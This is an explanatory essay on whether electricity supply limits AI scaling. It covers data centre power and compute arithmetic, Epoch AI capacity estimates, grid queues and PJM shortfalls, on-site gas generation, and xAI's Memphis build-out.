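# Fusion power, photonic computing and the energy limits on AI scaling

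## How electricity becomes AI computation

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. The chips use electricity to do arithmetic, and nearly all of that electricity leaves the building as heat. Developers have made their systems more capable largely by giving them more computation, which is called scaling, and the biggest data centres now need as much electricity as a city. People disagree about whether the supply of electricity will stop this growth. Some think electricity is already the scarcest input, while others expect that companies rich enough to buy the chips will also manage to buy the power plants. Two young technologies often come up in this debate. Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, and photonic computing does part of a chip's arithmetic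 with light so that each calculation takes less energy.

These positions all turn on a few quantities and one equation that connects them.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Its unit is the watt, which equals one joule per second. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data centre that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

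Electricity bills depend mostly on energy use, but data centre builders have to consider power first, because the wires, transformers and generators must handle the site's highest draw at any moment. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents, and it produces most of the public figures on the subject. AI companies also now state their own size in units of power. OpenAI put its computing capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

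### Training and inference

One of the two main jobs of AI chips is training, in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of data. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a recent frontier training run, one that produces a model as capable as any available, takes around 10²⁶ calculations. If everyone on Earth did one of those calculations every second, the job would take about 400 million years. The final training run accounted for less than a quarter of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on computing for research and development. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

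Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. One chatbot answer takes roughly 10¹⁴ calculations, so it takes about a trillion answers to match the calculations in one training run. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a thousand answers for each of them would reach that total. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave oven uses more than that in ten seconds. AI agents, which work through long tasks such as writing software, use much more computation per request than chatbots do.

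### From the grid connection to the chip

About 41% of the electricity that enters an AI data centre reaches the AI chips, according to Epoch AI's calculation from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 system. For each watt the AI chips draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors and the links between chips. Network switches and management machines outside the servers bring the total to 1.74 watts. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment bring it to 2.44 watts.

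IT power, the 1.74 in that chain, is the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. Operators usually report PUE as an annual average, which for Google was 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. But a grid connection has to cover the hour of highest demand, and cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore uses a peak PUE, by default 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

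A site with 1 GW of IT power thus needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW of supply. Epoch AI cautions that companies and utilities often quote total facility power rather than IT power. The figure is often for the campus they hope to finish years from now. A "gigawatt campus" with a peak PUE of 1.4 will have about 0.7 GW for its computers once it is complete, and may have much less today.

### Counting the arithmetic

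The calculations in an AI model are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers that can have fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and depends on how many bits it uses for each number. According to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data sheet from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB300 peaks at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia normally advertises speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips part of the work. For most purposes, the actual speed is half the advertised one.

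Performance per watt is a chip's speed divided by the power it draws. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel, and FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule.

Companies use many different chips, so researchers express their computing capacity in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times that capacity, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes this measure as an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' stated specifications, and their actual performance differs.

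### One equation and a worked example

The quantities fit together like this:

computation done = power × operations per joule × utilisation × time

Power multiplied by time gives energy in joules, and multiplying that by operations per joule gives the number of operations. Utilisation is the fraction of the hardware's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and large systems break down and restart. New power plants, fusion or otherwise, raise the available power, while photonic chips would raise the number of operations per joule.

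Take a site with 1 GW of IT power, full of GB300 chips. The chip alone draws up to 1,400 watts. With its share of the host processor, the network cards and some cooling, SemiAnalysis puts the figure at about 2.12 kW. One gigawatt then runs about 472,000 chips. At 5,000 trillion FLOP/s each, in 8-bit arithmetic, they have a combined peak of 2.36 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 2.36 × 10¹² operations for every joule. Now assume 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

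10⁹ watts × 2.36 × 10¹² FLOP per joule × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about eighty times the 10²⁶ of Ostrovsky's frontier run. If the hardware drew its full gigawatt for all hundred days, it would use 2.4 TWh. At a PUE of 1.4, the whole site would use about 3.4 TWh, as much as nearly 1.2 million average American households use in that time.

This result depends on the assumed power per chip and utilisation. Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74, which comes from the older GB200, would put each GB300 at 2.44 kW. The site would then hold about 410,000 chips and perform 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Utilisation matters more, because with the same grid connection the original total falls to about 6 × 10²⁷ at 30% and rises to about 10²⁸ at 50%. A chip waiting for data still draws power, so poor utilisation wastes electricity as well as time.

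### How much capacity exists

At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. To estimate this, Epoch AI added up the rated power of all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold, then multiplied by 2.5 to cover the rest of each facility, including servers, networks and cooling. Epoch AI assumed that every chip was installed and running at full power at the same time.

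The total has grown since. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. A few days later, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the remaining capacity needs the same power per unit of computing, the world total is roughly 44 GW, with a corresponding range of 26 to 68 GW.

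Capacity is also well above consumption. Epoch AI puts the average draw of these sites at 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, gave a far lower figure, projecting that generative AI would consume 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025. Adjusting for the different definitions closes only part of the gap. Removing cooling and other overhead from the 30 GW at a PUE of 1.4, and allowing for 60 to 80% average draw, leaves 13 to 17 GW, still about three times Uptime Institute's figure. Uptime Institute counts only generative AI, and Epoch AI counts chips that may still be waiting for installation, but the remaining difference is large enough that anyone who quotes a total for AI's electricity use should say which kind of total it is.

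On 6 November 2026, the largest single site was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 946 MW, and Abilene in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had about 824 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, making it the largest. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the 9% gap between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 in early November was too small to show which was larger.

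On 27 November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first by power, but Colossus 2 already led by computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100e to New Carlisle's 818,000. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the end of the month, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
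| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity because it has higher performance per watt. Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft mostly use Nvidia chips, which do more 8-bit arithmetic per joule. The worked example above comes to about 1,190 H100e per megawatt, in line with the Nvidia sites. This agreement is slightly weaker support for the example than it seems, because for most sites Epoch AI infers computing capacity from the power and what it knows of the owner's chip purchases.

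Efficiency also explains why the record for computing capacity grows faster than the record for IT power at a single site. Since mid-2024, the power record has doubled every ten months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The ratio of these rates implies that performance per watt at the record sites has risen by about 40% a year, which matches the yearly improvement in AI chips reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Both trends are steeper than they used to be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to early 2025, while their power needs doubled every year.

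The ten-month figure rests on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record, and the 90% interval runs from eight to thirteen months. The trend may not last, since the three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Epoch AI treats this shortfall as weak evidence of a slowdown at most, because the sample is small and its estimates of each site's power and opening date are uncertain.

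### What "energy limit" can mean

An input is a binding constraint when more of it would raise output but more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a company owns 60,000 GB300 chips, but its site can supply only 100 MW of IT power. At 2.12 kW per chip, that is enough to run about 47,000 chips, leaving 13,000 idle. Buying more chips would not raise output, but another 10 MW would power about 4,700 of the idle ones. Power remains the binding constraint until the site reaches about 127 MW, enough to run all 60,000 chips. Beyond that, the number of chips limits output. The binding constraint can therefore vary between sites and change over time.

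People who say that energy limits AI may mean different shortages. One is a shortage of total electricity across a country or the world, which present consumption does not suggest. Ostrovsky puts AI at a few percent of American electricity use, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. In one scenario in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, all data centres together reach 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030. The worry is about growth, since a few percent that doubles every year quickly becomes a large share.

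Electricity can also be plentiful overall but unavailable where and when a data centre needs it. A data centre needs hundreds of megawatts at one site by the time its chips arrive, and surplus generation three states away doesn't help without the lines to carry it. Ostrovsky says that AI companies are short of grid connections and that many have turned to gas turbines on their own land for this reason. xAI (later renamed SpaceXAI) used such turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into service in 122 days.

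Finally, the electricity may be available but cost too much. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large buyer pays $2.31 an hour to own and run a GB300 chip, including the server, the building, the power and the cost of capital. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip's 2.12 kW accounts for 21 cents of that. If the price of electricity doubled, an hour's computing would cost about 9% more. A late grid connection is much more expensive, because the owner of a chip waiting for power saves 21 cents an hour but still pays most of the other $2.10.

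## The case that electricity now limits AI

Several AI industry leaders describe electricity as a limit on the industry's growth. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicts that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said the company would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it". Both remarks appear in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), a magazine essay on the US grid. In *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Liu (2026) writes that Elon Musk said earlier in 2026 that electricity had become the main bottleneck for American AI. Liu also cites Huang's estimate that each quarter of delay in opening a 1 GW data centre means about $10 billion in lost revenue.

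All three men would gain if governments sped up power projects, and Huang sells chips whose efficiency matters more when power is short. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than grid operators' records.

Maryam Cope states the view in its most general form in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank: "Power is now the significant binding constraint on AI progress." Under "Watt's Law", AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which Cope would measure in tokens per joule (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). This is close to the equation for computation given earlier, with tokens in place of FLOP. But the equation holds whichever input is scarce, so it can't show that power is the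 scarce one. Cope's evidence for that comes largely from the industry's own warnings. For example, ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, told investors that energy use could cap training.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Anthropic reached this figure in two ways. First, outside forecasts for AI worldwide in 2028 ranged from about 80 to 117 GW, and the United States accounted for almost half of the world's data centre power use. Second, Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a 5 GW data centre in 2028. If a handful of American companies each had one, they would need 20 to 25 GW for training, and inference would need about as much again or more.

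The training half of that estimate now looks high. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028 has about 2.3 GW of IT power, or roughly 3 GW with cooling. Someone who thinks electricity is the limit could answer that a shortage would produce smaller sites. Anthropic also argued that the problem is largely American, since China had added over 400 GW of generating capacity in a year and the United States had added several dozen.

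### How much electricity data centres will need

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in April 2026 that the world's data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused data centres would triple. That is total growth of about 14% a year, slower than the 17% of 2025, even though investment is booming. The IEA says shortages of equipment, grid connections and chips make faster near-term growth less likely. Its projection is therefore a forecast of what companies will manage to run, which may be well below what they want to run.

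*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the government's Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, forecasts electricity use in the United States alone and leaves out such limits. It starts with market analysts' forecasts of server and AI chip shipments, estimates how many will be running each year, multiplies by the average power of each type, and adds cooling and other overhead. The result is 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, compared with 192 TWh and 4.7% in 2024. The full range is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%. Shipping 15% fewer AI chips would lower the central figure to 578 TWh, while running inference servers harder and letting them draw more power when idle would raise it to 782 TWh.

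The model assumes that power is available for every chip. Its central case also counts all the custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves as running in the United States, although some run abroad. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The central estimate of 649 TWh for the United States would be 68% of the IEA's central figure for data centre consumption worldwide, so the two are hard to reconcile.

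Grid planners need this figure in units of power, and 649 TWh over a year is an average draw of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about half of the connection capacity they reserve, which gives 148 GW of connections in 2030. Other forecasters also expect steep growth. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030. Goldman Sachs expects their demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

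The most quoted estimate of the shortage comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley and has changed several times. In the version current in August, as explained by the investment publisher The Motley Fool (2026), American data centres would need 68 GW between 2026 and 2028. Projects under construction accounted for 15 GW and available or contracted grid capacity for another 15 GW, leaving a gap of 38 GW. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* gives a need of 74 GW and a gap of 49 GW. In November, Liu reported a need of 97 GW by 2028 and a gap of 70 GW, or 33 GW once developers have installed their own generation.

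EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) matches that last figure, giving a gap of 32 GW, about 34% of the need, and says it could reach 72 GW in 2029. According to Li's article on a Chinese financial news site, *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, the bank's assumptions include about 19 GW of gas turbines and engines at data centres and 6 GW of fuel cells.

A gap between two large forecasts is very sensitive to errors in either. If the need in 2028 were 20% below 97 GW and supply stayed the same, the net gap would shrink from 33 GW to about 14 GW. The gap would not be visible on the grid, because data centres without power don't open. The figure is best read as a forecast of how much data-centre capacity will open late, be built abroad or never be built.

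### How a data centre gets connected

A large user can't simply order a thicker cable. Works in Progress describes a process that is roughly the same on every major American grid:

1. The developer asks for a certain number of megawatts at a certain place and joins the interconnection queue.
2. The grid operator simulates the flow of power at peak demand with the new user added. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it.
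3. The developer sees the cost and decides whether to go on. If so, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes a second price.
4. The developer signs an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.

New power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue, so a data centre may wait both for its own connection and for the plants that would supply it.

Most grid operators have traditionally taken connection requests in order of arrival and charged very little for them, so developers file before they have customers and request several locations for one project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can disturb the projects behind it. If the first project in line needs a new transformer, for example, the operator studies the second project on the assumption that the transformer will exist. If the first developer then drops out, nobody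 builds the transformer, and the operator may have to study the second project again. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had begun operating. Long waits and unpredictable bills give developers more reason to file speculative requests, which lengthen the queue further.

The median power plant that came through the grid-connection queue in 2005 had waited less than 20 months, compared with 55 months in 2023. Comparable national records for data centres are harder to find, but *'Capital alone no longer clears a site'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley estimates waits have reached five to seven years in some regions.

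The length of a queue is a poor measure of real demand. In August 2026 the Texas governor's office counted more than 474 GW of pending requests, about 90% of them tied to data centres. As of late 2025, Texas's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW at once, and the Berkeley estimate for all US data centres in 2030 is 148 GW. Most of the Texan projects can't be real, and the governor has ordered an audit of them.

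Even a signed agreement may not bring power on time. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), describes utilities that promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get the equipment. Customers may have to post large deposits or commit to paying for power whether they use it or not, but the utilities often face no penalty for being late.

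### Firm capacity

A grid connection is of little use when the grid has no power to spare. Operators therefore plan around firm capacity, the generation they can count on when the system is under most strain. They credit a gas plant with less than its full rating because it sometimes breaks down and because extreme weather can disable many gas plants at once. They credit solar panels with a much smaller share of their rating, and that share falls as a region installs more of them.

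The first solar farms on a grid help on hot afternoons, when air conditioners run hardest. But all solar farms produce at about the same hours. Once there are enough of them, the hour with the highest risk of a shortage moves from the afternoon to the evening, when another solar farm adds almost nothing. Wind farms in one region have a similar problem because they share the same weather.

Batteries lose credit because they can supply full power for only a limited time. A 1 GW battery that lasts four hours stores 4 GWh, so it can cover a 1 GW shortage for four hours. Once the grid has enough of these batteries to cover short shortages, the remaining risk is a longer one. The same battery can supply only 0.5 GW throughout an eight-hour shortage, so its credit falls accordingly. Eight-hour batteries would receive more credit at first, but their credit would also fall once there were enough of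 them to cover eight-hour shortages.

The discounts are large. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, adopted a stricter method for its 2025/26 capacity auction. The solar capacity on offer fell from 4,234 MW to 1,337 MW and the gas capacity from 85,469 MW to 66,354 MW, according to the PJM presentation *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025). Some plants will also have joined or left between the auctions, so the new method may not explain the whole change.

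This is why Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 20 GW of new solar and more than 20 GW of new batteries a year, but only about 15 GW of additional firm capacity from all sources together. They expect data centre construction to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, much faster growth than in the Berkeley laboratory's figures. But their conclusion does not depend on this forecast. In the Berkeley figures, the average draw of data centres rises by 8.7 GW a year, and the national forecast that Smith and colleagues used implies that all other users add 17.6 GW a year. Total demand would therefore grow by about 26 GW a year, before any reserves, while firm supply would grow by only about 15 GW.

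The forecast that other users' consumption will grow by 24% in six years may be too high, since total American demand grew by less than 1% a year over the previous two decades. If their consumption grew at half the forecast rate, new demand would be about 17.5 GW a year, and the shortage would be much smaller.

### The headroom sum for PJM

Grid headroom is the firm capacity left for new users after a region has covered its peak demand and required reserves:

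headroom = firm supply − peak demand − required reserves

PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and publishes the numbers needed for this calculation. It holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to commit to having their plants available in a given year. For 2027/28, it forecast a peak demand of 164,579 MW and wanted installed capacity 20% above that, enough to limit shortages to about one in ten years. PJM credits the average plant with 77.2% of its rated capacity. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.772 gives about 0.926, so PJM needed 164,579 × 0.926, or about 152,400 MW, of firm capacity to cover both the peak and the reserves.

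It is lower than the peak alone because the discounts reflect the worst hours of the year, when many plants fail together. At an ordinary summer peak, more of the installed capacity will run.

The auction secured 134,478 MW. Utilities that arrange their own supply brought another 11,299 MW, for a total of 145,777 MW. The sum is then:

145,777 − 152,400 = −6,623 MW

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 6,517 MW, after subtracting 106.5 MW from the requirement for customers who had agreed to cut their use when prices rise. The reserve margin for the whole region was 14.8%. PJM would have to run with thinner reserves and more risk, according to the American Public Power Association, but the shortfall does not mean there will be blackouts.

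High prices had already given investors a strong incentive to build. PJM paid $28.92 per megawatt per day for capacity in 2024/25 and $333.44 for 2027/28, the most its rules allowed. The price cap excluded only about 810 MW of offers, so the available plants could not have closed the supply gap even without it. The next auction, in July 2026, also ended at the cap and fell 6,831 MW short, according to PJM (2026). It drew only about 525 MW of new resources, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, Utility Dive reported. Higher prices may still bring more plants, but they have had little effect so far.

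### Waiting for turbines and transformers

A developer with money, land and a grid agreement still has to wait for machinery. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put delivery times for gas turbines, and for the transformers that connect a plant's generators to high-voltage lines, at three to four years, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. A gas plant that used to take two years from start to finish now takes at least four, and the most efficient type takes up to six. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027.

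Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and factories can't expand that quickly. Workers are scarce too. Li cites a CSIS estimate that the country needs more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030, and that its current workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas power a year. Some data centre developers now generate electricity on site, often with smaller engines and fuel cells that they can get sooner.

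### Local opposition

Morgan Stanley told its clients in August 2026 that "capital alone no longer clears a site." Lichtenberg reports that the bank thinks developers must now treat local resistance as a cost and a risk, as they do land and labour. Residents object to higher electricity bills, strained water supplies, noise, and new transmission lines across their fields. The bank says resistance grows faster than project size, which is a problem for an industry that wants gigawatt campuses.

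*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters went against data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. These votes took place only where the issue was contentious enough to reach a ballot, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country. But a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Evidence supports some of the complaints about electricity bills. Arshad describes a Cornell University study of four grids, which found that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025.

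Opposition also stops power plants. PJM cites an estimate from Columbia University that at least 30% of large wind and solar projects fail while developers are seeking site approval. Only part of the resistance to data centres is evidence that electricity limits AI, because a town that objects to noise or the loss of farmland would do so however much power the grid had.

### Too few power plants or too few connections

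People who think electricity limits AI disagree about what is missing. Works in Progress argues that "America has the electricity to power its data centers" but lacks a quick way to deliver it. Grids are built for a few peak hours a year, and in Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. The magazine proposes auctioning earlier places in the queue to connect to the grid, so that the most valuable projects go first. It also proposes letting power plants connect before the utility finishes its upgrades, provided they switch off when lines are overloaded. Texas already does this by default, which largely explains why projects there get through the queue faster than anywhere else in the country.

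Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the main shortage is of generation, though they also count transmission as a bottleneck. Their best evidence again comes from PJM, where projects totaling about 57 GW have finished their studies and signed or been offered connection agreements. PJM says many of these have slowed or stopped for reasons outside its control. Since 2020, developers have also terminated signed agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas power, largely because of problems with permits, equipment or finance.

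For PJM over the next few years, there is a stronger case that the main obstacle is building generation, not getting through the queue. If the queue were the main obstacle, more of the projects that got through it would be under construction. PJM has an interest in making this argument, since critics blame its queue for the shortage, but the terminated agreements are hard to dismiss. The queue did contribute to the shortage. Most plants able to open by June 2027 had applied between 2015 and 2021, so their developers planned them before demand and prices surged.

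The argument about unused capacity also holds. PJM's deficit occurs in the hours of greatest strain, and a data centre that could cut its draw in those hours would need less firm capacity the rest of the year. Utility Dive reports that PJM is preparing a "connect and manage" framework for data centres. New connection rules don't depend on obtaining a turbine, whereas a gas plant begun in late 2026 is unlikely to run before late 2030.

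## The case that money can solve the power problem

A company that can't get grid power in time may be able to buy electricity some other way. In December 2025 Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain. The essay's subtitle calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". Posts in the newsletter give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who are prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

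### Electricity's share of the cost

At $60 per megawatt-hour, the 8.76 TWh that a steady 1 GW site uses in a year costs about $526 million.

The chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate programme, a $500 billion plan for new data centres, to exceed 9 GW by 2029, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. If the owner has to recover that money in five years because AI chips go out of date quickly, the capital cost is about $11.1 billion a year per gigawatt, and electricity makes up 4.5% of the combined cost. The table shows how the total changes with the price of electricity.

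| Electricity price per MWh | Yearly electricity bill | Yearly total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $11.1 billion | −4.5% |
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $11.6 billion | none |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | $12.2 billion | +4.5% |
| $300 | $2.63 billion | $13.7 billion | +18% |

Electricity makes up less than 5% of the total cost of computing, so someone who needs computing badly can pay several times the usual price for power.

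Electricity's share of the total depends on the capital cost. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the same $500 billion would pay for 15 to 25 GW, or $20 to $33 billion per gigawatt. At $20 billion per gigawatt, electricity would be about 12% of the total. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.31 an hour for a GB300 chip is a useful check because it includes the cost of capital, which the table leaves out. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity is about 6% of that hourly cost.

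### What earlier power is worth

If the 1 GW site is finished but has no power, each month of waiting wastes about $930 million of capital cost, which would pay for more than a year and a half of electricity. An owner can avoid some of the waste by ordering chips later, but then loses the revenue those chips would have earned.

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts that revenue at $10 to $12 million a year for each megawatt of computing that a cloud company rents out. At that rate, opening a 200 MW data centre six months early would bring in $1 to $1.2 billion. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a developer selling access to its own models can take in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%. A power plant for a separate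 1 GW site typically costs about $5 billion, or roughly 20 days of that revenue.

These two revenue figures come from different businesses. If SemiAnalysis's cost per chip is right, a cloud company that rents out a gigawatt for $10 to $12 billion a year spends about $9.6 billion of that on running and paying off the hardware. Paying for a $5 billion power plant out of the remainder could take years. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can pay almost any price for power, but only as long as customers pay enough to keep the developers' margins high.

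Many people who think electricity is the limit accept this reasoning about price. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing, and its central principle is "speed-to-power", meaning how soon a data centre can get electricity. The two sides disagree about how much power is available to buy early.

### Power plants at the data centre

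Behind-the-meter power is electricity that sites generate on their own side of the utility meter. Some of these sites have no grid connection. Many others use their own plant until the utility connects them, then keep it as a backup. Most of the plants run on natural gas.

The most efficient gas plants are too slow for this purpose. They use large turbines and capture the exhaust heat to make more electricity, and construction alone takes about two years once the turbines arrive. Data centre developers have turned to smaller machines, for which Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

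| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Delivery and installation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months to deliver, 2–4 weeks to install | Full order books |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months to deliver | Full order books |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months to deliver, up to 10 more to install the larger ones | Many machines to service |
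| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | High price, and cells that last 5–6 years |

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still emit carbon dioxide, but very little of the pollution that harms people nearby.

Money does shorten the wait for generating equipment. By September 2026 the main turbine manufacturers had sold out until after 2030, but buyers had begun trading places in the production schedule. In one such deal the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Other buyers went to engine makers. The number of manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. This growth is what we would expect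 if high prices bring in new suppliers.

Other shortages are harder to solve with money. Four Western companies make most of the blades for gas turbines, and they also supply aircraft manufacturers. An on-site plant needs transformers and switchgear, which data centres also use in large quantities. Holbrook and colleagues expect the data centre industry to be 288,000 construction workers short in 2027. Installing piston engines makes that shortage worse because it takes electricians away from the data centre next door.

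Smaller developers may not be able to raise the money. Lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer. The customer wants a credible opening date before signing, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on the equipment. Elon Musk's xAI avoided the problem by building a power plant for its own use, probably with shareholders' money.

### xAI in Memphis

In 2024 xAI built Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months. It rented 16 MW turbines small enough to move by truck rather than wait for new ones to be built, and added 34 truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid. For Colossus 2, xAI bought an empty Memphis warehouse in March 2025, and by late August SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling equipment there for about 200 MW. Oracle and its partners took 15 months to reach the same stage at a site for OpenAI.

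xAI reportedly gained some of this speed by installing its first turbines without pollution controls. Ostrovsky describes an analysis for *TIME* in which University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it classed them as temporary, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. xAI spent heavily, but it also needed a state that would let it start before permitting was finished, and no amount of money could have bought the same schedule in a stricter state.

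### Permits and pipelines

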